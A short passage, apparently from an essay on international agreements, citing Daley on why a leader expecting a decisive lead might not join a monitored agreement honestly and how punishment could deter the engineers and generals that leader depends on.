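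A leader who expects a decisive lead might never join a monitored agreement honestly. Daley observes that a country in that position has no reason to warn its rivals. Punishment might still deter the people the leader needs, such as engineers and generals. They would share the penalties if the project failed but receive only a small part of the gains if it succeeded, and they may be less sure than the leader that it will succeed.
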